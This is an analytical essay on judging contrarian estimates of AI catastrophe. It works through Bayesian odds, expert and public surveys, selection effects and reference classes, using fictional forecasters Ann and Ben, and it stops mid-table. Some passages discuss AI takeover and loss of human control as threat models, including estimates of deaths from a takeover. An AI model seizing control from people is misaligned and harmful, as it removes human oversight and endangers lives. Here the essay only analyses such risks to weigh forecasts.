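# When a contrarian view about AI outcomes is justified despite informed disagreement

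## The question, the terms and a running example

Estimates of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end in catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, regards any such figure as a wild guess but thinks catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this spread arises because "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, but most of it probably reflects real disagreement among people who know the field and have heard the opposing arguments.

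Anyone whose estimate lies near one of the ends holds a contrarian view, meaning a view about the facts that most of the relevant informed people reject. Being in the minority is not in itself a mistake, but the informed people who disagree may be right, and a contrarian needs a reason beyond feeling convinced to think they are wrong.

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2014) asked how much evidence a person needs before concluding that a view "is justified despite the informed disagreement of others". Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had one of his own views in mind. He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would most likely have an extremely bad long-term effect. A new survey of the hundred most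 cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. He also had the impression that he was an outlier among the people who had thought about the matter longest and whose reasoning he generally trusted, though nobody had surveyed them.

A post from his institute later that year, MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), gives some of the reasoning behind such pessimism. Even if the first teams to build AGI are wise, smaller and less wise teams will find it easier to follow as time passes. The post also raises the objection that an observer in 1950 might have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for half a century, yet humanity did avoid it, if only barely. The post grants that this deserves thought but still expresses worry, preferring to judge by the kinds of things people have succeeded and failed at. A reader can find both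 the argument and the objection sensible and still have no idea whether together they support a probability of 20% or 90%.

Muehlhauser's 2014 essay was mainly about the preliminary question of how to tell whether one's view is contrarian. He also named an approach for judging whether such a view is justified, which he had described in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). It involves taking several estimates from similar past cases, weighting them, and then correcting the result by reasoning about the case at hand. He left applying it to contrarian views for a future post.

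### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Asking "how much evidence" makes sense only if there is a unit for measuring evidence. Probability theory has one, which takes four terms to explain. A **credence** is the probability a person gives to a claim. A **prior** is the person's credence before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. **Odds** are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

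Suppose Maria comes home on a weekday evening and wonders whether her flatmate is out. He goes out about one such evening in five, so her prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then she notices that his coat is not on its hook. On evenings when he is out, the coat is missing 90% of the time. On evenings when he is in, it is missing 15% of the time, because he sometimes drops it in his bedroom. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, which is 6. The rule for changing one's mind, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

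new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 that he is out become 6 to 4, a credence of 60%. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 100 weekday evenings, he is out on 20, and the coat is missing on 18 of those. He is in on the other 80, and the coat is missing on 12 of those. So the coat is missing on 30 evenings, and he is out on 18 of them, or 60%.

Now Maria sees a light under his door. The light is on during 10% of the evenings when he is out and 40% of the evenings when he is in. The likelihood ratio is one quarter, which counts against his being out, so the odds fall from 6:4 to 6:16 and her credence that he is out falls to about 27%. She can multiply by both ratios only if the two clues are separate. If he tends to carry his coat into his room on the evenings when he sits there with the light on, she would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

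The arithmetic is easy, and for a question like Maria's so are the inputs, because she has lived through hundreds of evenings. Harder questions still require asking about both halves of the ratio. Evidence that fits a view perfectly doesn't support it if the same evidence would have turned up just as often with the view false. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the economist Robin Hanson makes an equivalent demand of contrarians. He argues that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, so a contrarian who wants more than the usual low credence from outsiders should point to signs that outsiders can see and that correlate with contrarians being right. Sincerity and long study don't qualify if mistaken contrarians have as much of both.

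### Two senses of a strong prior

People on both sides of arguments about AI accuse each other of having a "strong prior". The phrase can mean that the prior probability is extreme, close to 0 or 100%, or that evidence would barely change it, whatever its value.

A credence can be resistant to new evidence without being extreme. Suppose one person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. Another has just bought a coin in a magic shop and considers every possible bias equally likely. Both have a credence of 50% that their next toss will be heads. Each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row. The first person's credence rises to 50.5%, while the second's rises to 11 in 12, or about 92%. An onlooker who knew only their original credences could not have predicted whose would change more.

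A lottery ticket is an example of the reverse. Its owner has one chance in ten million of holding the winning numbers, which is about as extreme as everyday credences get. She then sees her numbers printed in the newspaper. Suppose the newspaper misprints the result one time in a thousand, and a misprint is no more likely to show her numbers than any others. The chance of seeing her numbers in print without having won is then about one in ten billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore around ten billion, and this single report moves her odds of having won from about 1 in 10 million to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

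The multiplication rule has no separate term for how firmly someone holds a view. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio of some evidence must multiply their odds by the same factor, however stubborn either of them is. Resistance to evidence can therefore only take the form of likelihood ratios closer to 1. For the person with the long record, ten heads have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 on the question of the next toss; for the owner of the trick coin, it is 11. A low ratio is sometimes justified, as it is after the 1,000 tosses, but sometimes it just means that a person has an explanation ready for anything that might happen.

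We can therefore ask someone with an extreme probability what evidence moved them so far from even odds, and someone with a resistant view what they would expect to see if it were wrong. Someone at 95% might have a good answer to both questions, and someone at 30%, which sounds moderate, might have no answer to either.

### Why long-term AI outcomes are a hard case

Maria could count evenings, and a weather forecaster can look back at every day with a 70% forecast of rain and check that it rained on about 70% of them. An AI catastrophe on the scale that worries people happens once or never, so we can't calculate its frequency from past cases, and a single outcome is weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. Someone who predicted a catastrophe with 90% probability and saw none can fairly reply that they had left a 10% chance of that.

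The outcome also arrives late. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how well people had forecast ten or more years ahead, but reported that he could learn little of value from past attempts. Forecasters had seldom put numbers on their confidence. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, so he could not tell hard predictions from easy ones. Many forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong: one from 1964 was that automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else would have counted. Well-designed experiments would avoid these faults, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result. For a claim about the year 2100, the wait is over seventy years, and few of the adults now arguing about it will live to see the outcome.

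So nobody has a track record on the question itself. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that the people with the best claim to be experts on the effects of AGI, including himself, knew the arguments thoroughly but had no unusual record of predicting long-term AI outcomes. As far as he knew, they had no such record on short-term politics or technology either. Some generalist forecasters do have measured records, but Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known research programme of this kind, covered only the next one to six months. People disagree about whether skill at forecasting six months ahead carries over to seventy years.

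Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. His own guess is 10% to 20%. The remark fairly describes how people arrive at these numbers, but it doesn't make all the numbers equally good. Nor does it excuse anyone from having one, because a person who decides whether to work on AI safety, or whether to support a costly law, acts on some rough credence whether or not they write it down. If anything, the remark should trouble people at the extremes most. Ignorance is an odd basis for a guess of 90%. Someone near zero has a better reply, which is that most of the specific disasters people can imagine never occur, so ignorance ought to produce a very low number. Whether that reply works depends on which past cases resemble this one.

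### Ann and Ben

The running example in this report is the claim that if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, an AI catastrophe will occur by 2100. "AI catastrophe" means that within some five-year period AI directly kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, which at today's population is over 800 million people. "Rapidly" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Both definitions follow the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert put the probability at 10%.

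Ann and Ben are fictional. Ann's credence in the claim is 90%. Ben's is 0.1%.

| | Credence | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Panel median | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Ann | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Ben | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |

All three figures are conditional. They give the chance of catastrophe if rapid progress happens before 2030. Someone could agree with Ann's 90% and still expect the century to go well, because they think such progress is very unlikely. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the disagreement no longer applies, and neither side has been shown to be right.

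People do hold views like Ann's and Ben's. Yampolskiy's published figure is higher than Ann's. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its sceptical group, mainly generalist forecasters with strong records on short-term questions, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. That is a different event from the one Ann and Ben are arguing about, so the match with Ben's number is loose, but it shows that careful people hold views like his.

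Ann and Ben are both contrarians, though this is easy to miss about Ben because he is only about 10 percentage points from the panel, while Ann is 80 points away. But evidence acts on odds, and in odds Ben is further from the panel than Ann is. The panel's odds are 111 times his, while Ann's are 81 times the panel's. At least half of the experts said 10% or less, far below Ann's figure, and at least half said 10% or more, which is at least a hundred times Ben's.

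What happens this century won't settle their argument cleanly either. Suppose that rapid progress comes and 2100 passes without a catastrophe. Ann gave that outcome 10% and Ben gave it 99.9%, so it favours Ben's number by a factor of about ten. That is meaningful evidence, but chance could explain it. If the catastrophe does come, it favours Ann's number by a factor of 900. Being wrong would count far more heavily against Ben than against Ann, because his credence is more extreme.

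Every test from here on applies to both Ann and Ben, for a practical reason as well as for fairness. Suppose Ann says that the panel's 10% deserves little weight because the panel has no record on the long-term effects of AI. Ben can say the same thing. They can't both be right about the catastrophe, so this complaint, even if it is true, can't by itself justify either view. It is a reason to give the panel's estimate less weight, but it doesn't show whether the probability should be higher or lower. Ann also needs evidence for a higher probability, of a kind that would be less likely to turn up if she were wrong, and Ben needs evidence for a lower one.

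## Stating the view and finding out who disagrees with it

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade". Hubinger's period runs to 2036, while the decade in the summary ends in 2029 or 2030. A reader who saw only the summary and found the figure absurd might not disagree with what he wrote. Hubinger was also talking about AI more advanced than that of 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he later said that the risk from the models then available was low.

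People who seem to disagree about AI are often answering different questions, so anyone with an unusual view should first write it down as a claim, with an outcome, a date and any conditions.

### Outcome, date and conditions

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists two higher figures beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three figures can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and conditions. Irving's covers the next decade and everything after it, so he could agree with Hubinger about the next ten years. And if Williams thought that a slowdown was 80% likely and would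 remove the danger for those three years, his overall figure would be only 14%.

People also have different outcomes in mind. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Humanity could lose control without going extinct. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs with the wrong goals took over, a large fraction of people would die but extinction would be unlikely.

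Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI permanently takes control from humans by 2100. They think a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 25% chance of killing everyone. Leaving aside disasters without a takeover, their credences are 40% for permanent loss of control, 20% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and 10% for extinction. A journalist could report any of these as the person's estimate of AI doom. Ann and Ben are arguing about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so Ann can't count a 40% credence in loss of control as near-agreement with her.

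Many surveys count much smaller events as catastrophes, so a person can expect an AI disaster and still side with Ben. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a large enough cyberattack could cause those losses without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accuracy on short-term questions, gave it 70%.

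Even people who set a high threshold for catastrophe can disagree about AI's role in the deaths. In the same survey, assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on Ann and Ben's scale from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one directly caused by AI. Some forecasters expected AI to become so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Two people who expect the same war might therefore disagree about whether it would count as an AI catastrophe.

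Words such as "bad" also express value judgments. Muehlhauser distinguished contrarian values from contrarian beliefs about the world, yet in 2014 he claimed that the effect of AGI would be "extremely bad". Two people could both expect AIs to run the world in 2100 but disagree about whether that would be a disaster. A poll of AI experts couldn't settle that moral disagreement.

Dates and conditions can change an answer a hundredfold. The institute's survey, the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), produced these median expert forecasts for an AI catastrophe on Ann and Ben's definition:

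| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would have an unconditional credence of 4%. That figure isn't comparable with Ann's 90%, which is conditional.

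The conditions need definitions. LEAP's rapid scenario requires AI to match the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research, which a system could achieve without being able to do physical tasks.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the forecasts people give. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the organisers don't know why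 the gap is so large.

People often leave their assumptions about regulation unstated. A commenter on a post by the writer Richard Hanania points out that some optimistic forecasts must already include the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Ann and Ben's claim leaves governments free to act, so both their estimates include a guess about whether governments will. If Ann assumes that governments will fail and Ben assumes that they will succeed, Ann and Ben disagree about politics but may agree about what unrestrained AI would do.

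Hidden assumptions about timing cause misunderstandings too. In the first AI Impacts survey, most of the 118 machine-learning researchers who answered one question thought that worries about AI rested largely on misunderstandings of the research. Katja Grace (2017), who leads the surveys, accepted some of this but suspected that the researchers had also misunderstood the worriers. She had the impression that AI researchers often see no point in worrying about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they assume anyone who is worried expects it soon.

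### Whose opinion counts

Once Ann and Ben have written down the claim, they can look for people who reject it, but how many they find will depend on which group they check. In *Is my view contrarian?* Muehlhauser uses his own atheism as an example. His view is contrarian in the general population, where only 2% of people are atheists, and among specialists in the arguments about God, who are mostly theologians and religious philosophers. But about 73% of philosophers are atheists, and in surveys more than 70% of physicists don't believe in a god. Trusting the narrowest specialists leads to contradictions, since most scholars of Allah's existence believe in Allah and most scholars of Yahweh's existence believe in Yahweh.

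AI researchers are the obvious experts to consult about AI outcomes. They know current methods, but Muehlhauser's impression was that they usually hadn't thought or read much about long-term effects. A later survey supports his impression. Grace reports in *FAQ* that AI Impacts asked its respondents in 2023 how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest.

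People who study AI's long-term effects know the arguments, but they have no standard credential and, as Muehlhauser conceded, no special record of accuracy. He calls them "scholastic experts" to distinguish them from people who reliably predict better than others. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only on short-term questions, and few of them specialize in AI.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed relying on a broad coalition of trustworthy people. As Muehlhauser describes it, the advice is to start from what such people would believe if they had one's own evidence and were trying to be accurate. Beckstead called this "elite common sense" and meant it as a strong prior, so moving away from it should take a good deal of evidence. To stop people from choosing whoever seems trustworthy to them, he asked for signs that many others would accept, such as academic success, business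 success or success in any competitive field that rewards accurate predictions. The coalition's members would normally defer to physicists about physics, give partial weight to economists and give less to philosophers.

Muehlhauser adapted the idea into what he called "mildly extrapolated elite opinion", for the narrower purpose of finding out whether a view is contrarian. The opinion is extrapolated because most trustworthy people haven't seen the evidence, so one has to ask what they would think if they had. The extrapolation is mild because it doesn't assume they know everything or can rewrite their own minds. He admitted that he didn't know how to pick the people, work out what they would think or weight their answers.

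A contrarian can most easily go wrong when working out what sensible people would think if they saw the evidence. Ann finds her evidence convincing, so she will tend to imagine that sensible people who saw it would end up near 90%, while Ben will imagine them near 0.1%. Each then gets back the view they started with. The method would be a better test if Ann and Ben chose real people before knowing their opinions, showed them the evidence, and accepted their answers.

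In practice Muehlhauser takes a simpler approach. If a question has a fairly obvious and trustworthy set of experts, he compares his view with theirs. If it doesn't, he stops trying to decide whether his view is contrarian and estimates the answer, remaining unsure how unusual his view is. This is sensible for someone who mainly wants to know what AI will do, but a contrarian could also use it to avoid having any opponents by finding fault with every group of experts.

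Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested to Muehlhauser that looking for worrying patterns is easier than defining contrarianism. He worried if most smart people thought he was "bonkers" about something, but less if they only thought he was wrong. He also worried if he disagreed with most of the people who had studied the subject more than he had and who generally thought like him. He was less troubled if the people who thought him bonkers had spent their lives on the subject inside a clearly dysfunctional system with a bad track record.

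Muehlhauser's account of his position in 2014 is close to a case of disagreeing with better-informed people who think as he does, because he seemed to be an outlier even among those whose reasoning he respected. If Ann is in the same position, she should worry more about disagreeing with such people than with the average AI researcher. Ben might reply to AI-risk specialists that their field is dysfunctional, and Ann might say the same about the AI industry. Either could be right, but they would need evidence other than the field's disagreement with them or its lack of a track record on the question.

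### Who joins each group, and why

People who don't believe in God are unlikely to spend a career on the arguments about God. Muehlhauser notes that this fills the field with believers, nearly all of whom believed before they knew the arguments. Commenters under his essay debated whether the same is true of AI risk. One thought it was, but another replied that children pick up religion at home, whereas people have to hear an argument that AI is dangerous before they can believe it. A third pointed out that people could get the idea from the *Terminator* films without hearing an argument.

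It matters whether people were convinced by arguments or by upbringing, but a field can give a misleading impression even if all its believers were convinced by arguments. Suppose 1,000 people carefully study the case for an AI catastrophe and it persuades 100 of them. Half of those 100 take jobs in the field, and so do 5 of the 900 who were not persuaded. The field then has 55 members, and 50 of them (91%) believe in the danger, although the case persuaded only 10% of the people who studied it. A survey of the field would miss the other 945.

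Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5%. The study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also mentions the change in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

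Among people who build AI, selection should usually work in the opposite direction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, and some developers who become frightened leave, which lowers the average worry among those who stay. For example, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that the companies were gambling with humanity's future.

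Fear of AI can also be a reason to join an AI company or stay at one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. He said this in a series of filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research released in the autumn of 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are alarmed, but they can't be used to estimate how common such alarm is.

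Both groups have something to gain from being believed. People who work on AI risk would lose funding and importance if the danger turned out to be small, and people who build AI could lose money if governments decided it was large. But talk of danger may also help to sell AI, because it suggests that the technology is powerful. When the Palisade interviews turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A suspicious viewer still wouldn't know whether to adjust her estimate up or down.

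Looking for people without the motive is more useful. Some of the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Few of them can have taken part because they cared about AI risk. Their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that campaigners didn't create the result. But it also makes the result less impressive as expert testimony, because people who have discussed a subject only a few times can't have based their estimates on much careful study. And since all these people had chosen to work in AI, the comparison can't show whether the whole profession is too relaxed about the risk.

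### Opinion at the end of 2026

In December 2024, AI Impacts ran the latest large survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities, and it published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About a tenth replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, which set no date, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. The median a year earlier was 5%.

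Ann and Ben can learn more from the spread than from the median. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. These are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 3. Ben's odds are about a tenth of the lower figure, and Ann's are 27 times the higher one. Ann is therefore further outside the range that holds the middle half of the researchers, even though Ben is further from the median. The comparison is only rough because the researchers were judging a different outcome, with no condition about rapid progress.

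Hanania's claim that the field "can't agree on anything" is too strong, since about three quarters of the researchers gave less than 25% and so largely agree that 90% is too high. But the quartiles do show that 2% and 20% are both well within the normal range of opinion, so a person with either estimate needs no special justification for disagreeing with the median.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers about AI's future, including the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew from, and its answers are two years old. Others object to the questions, as the headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Grace replies that four differently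 worded questions about such outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The wording did have some effect, since the share of respondents who gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

AI researchers can seem much less worried when a survey asks a different kind of question. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 of them, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because a researcher can believe that an existential catastrophe is possible and still be more concerned about something else.

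The polls from the autumn of 2026 are more recent but harder to use. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A median leaves out this last group, so surveys that report only numbers make experts look more willing to guess than they are.

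The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. About 30% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only about 10% expected it to be extremely bad. A pessimist could cite the first result and an optimist the second, but neither gives a probability of catastrophe, and a researcher could give both answers without contradicting themselves.

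Samples this small can also vary a great deal. Muehlhauser was wary of the poll that first suggested his view was unusual, which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later described in full. He pointed to two polls about quantum computers, taken at physics conferences in 2011 and 2013. The share of participants who expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years was 42% in 2011 and 22% in 2013. Nobody chose 50 to 100 years in 2011, but 21% did in 2013.

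*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), covers people outside AI research who come closer to Beckstead's broad coalition. Over half of them said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable. Someone who would accept a 1% risk and someone who would accept 30% could both have given that answer, so it is more useful for policy than for judging Ann's number or Ben's.

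The general public is more divided than any of these groups. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries on 13–15 September, just after Coxon's resignation put the subject in the headlines. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that on average 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Between 22% and 33%, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% in the United States thought destruction almost certain. Most people in these large minorities have probably not studied the arguments, so their views offer little support to either Ann or Ben.

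Ann's view is contrarian whichever of these groups she is compared with. Most AI researchers give far lower figures, and so did the median member of a self-selected Harvard audience. The three Chalmers professors come closest to her, but their answers were the most extreme in their own survey.

Whether Ben's view is contrarian depends more on whom he asks. It is contrarian among LEAP's experts and AI researchers, and even more so among the company insiders who have spoken publicly. His 0.1% would look normal among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, but the organisers put them in that group because they were sceptical. If Ben treats them as a sample of good forecasters in general, he makes the same mistake as someone who estimates expert opinion from the audience at Harvard.

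## Building a starting estimate from several reference classes

Ann and Ben can learn how unusual their views are by comparing themselves with other people, but not how likely an AI catastrophe is. For that, each needs a starting estimate. One argument for an estimate as low as Ben's is that most specific disasters people imagine never happen. This argument relies on a **reference class**, a set of similar past cases. Ann could respond with a different set in which things usually went badly. They would then have to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

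### Inside and outside views

An **outside view** is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out, while an **inside view** is based on reasoning about how the thing in question works. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the terms with an example from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Lovallo. To predict how long a team will take to design a curriculum, someone can study the team and its plans (the inside view) or find out how long earlier teams took (the outside view).

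For ordinary projects, the outside view is usually better. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes some of the evidence in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another experiment, people who first described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who gave only a date expected to finish 4 days early. Both groups finished about 3 days early, so thinking about the details had made the predictions worse.

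Muehlhauser gives an example of the opposite in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The speed at which processors carry out successive steps had risen for decades, through several changes in how chips worked, and an outside view suggested it would keep rising. An inside view pointed to trouble around 2005, because engineers were raising speeds faster than they were cutting the energy used by each calculation, so chips would produce too much heat. The rise ended in 2004.

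Some readers doubted that anyone had predicted this. A researcher working for Muehlhauser found that the semiconductor industry's standard forecasts had identified the physical problems well in advance and dated them fairly accurately. But the forecasts warned only that progress might stall, and the researcher found nobody who had said that it would. The industry's published speed projections, which it described as targets, stayed far too high until 2007. So the engineers had the right inside view but apparently didn't trust it enough to give up on the trend.

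Muehlhauser concludes that an outside view works best when past cases have a causal structure similar to the new one's. An inside view works best when people understand the causes well and know of few similar cases. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* mentions engineers, who can build a bridge unlike any earlier one because they have a tested theory of loads and materials. Nobody has a comparable theory of how machines more capable than people would behave, and nothing in the past closely resembles their arrival. Both methods are therefore poorly suited to forecasting an AI catastrophe.

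### When nothing similar has happened

Hanson and Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, have argued for years about what to do in such cases. Hanson thinks people invent theories far too easily about distant matters that they can't check. He recommends relying on abstractions that have already proved useful on familiar matters. These are general categories, such as "economic growth" or "intelligence", that let people apply lessons from one case to another. Economists have tested "growth" on many countries and periods, but nobody has been able to do the same with "self-improving AI" of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. In *Vet Abstractions*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the lack of such testing his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. He suggests, as one test, finding real examples and checking which of the abstract claims are true of them.

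Yudkowsky accepts outside views for homework, where each new case is like another ball drawn from the same barrel. For events with new underlying causes, he recommends a "weak inside view". This means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided. Taken literally, his rule might allow Ann to conclude that building machines more capable than people is very dangerous, but not to put the danger at 90%.

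Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about this on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. In his reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson defended a class he had proposed earlier, of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them, and one could count how many of those happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what the count would show before he chose the class. Hanson accepted that choosing data for its likely result can cause bias, but he thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on them. As evidence, he pointed to simple statistical models, which often beat expert intuition. But researchers can only show this where they have many outcomes to check, and they have none for AI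 catastrophes.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting kind of argument "reference class tennis". He gives three classes that people had proposed for self-improving AI:

- A commenter put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time.
- Hanson put it among the rare transitions to faster growth, which were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated that the next kind of growth would have a doubling time of one to two weeks.
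- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the old patterns were no guide at all.

Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that it was just like their examples. Yudkowsky suspects that people often start with the conclusion they want and then look for a class that supports it. Hanson wanted to favor categories that a substantial intellectual community had found useful on related problems, but he denied claiming that there was one true analogy.

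### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser avoids the dispute over which reference class to use by using all the plausible ones at once. He suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. A visitor to San Francisco choosing a restaurant can consult online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, and give most weight to whichever usually best predicts how much they enjoy a meal. Statisticians call this model combination. Muehlhauser would then adjust the result using an inside view, which for Ann and Ben means their own arguments about AI.

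The first step is to list the classes, including the ones an opponent would choose. Suppose that Ann and Ben agree on three. They then estimate how often cases in each class ended in a catastrophe of the relevant size, give each class a weight so that the weights add up to 1, multiply, and add the results. The figures here are invented:

| Reference class | Chance of catastrophe | Weight | Contribution |
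|---|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| More capable species meeting less capable ones | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Informed warnings of disaster | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Combined estimate | | 1 | about 8.4% |

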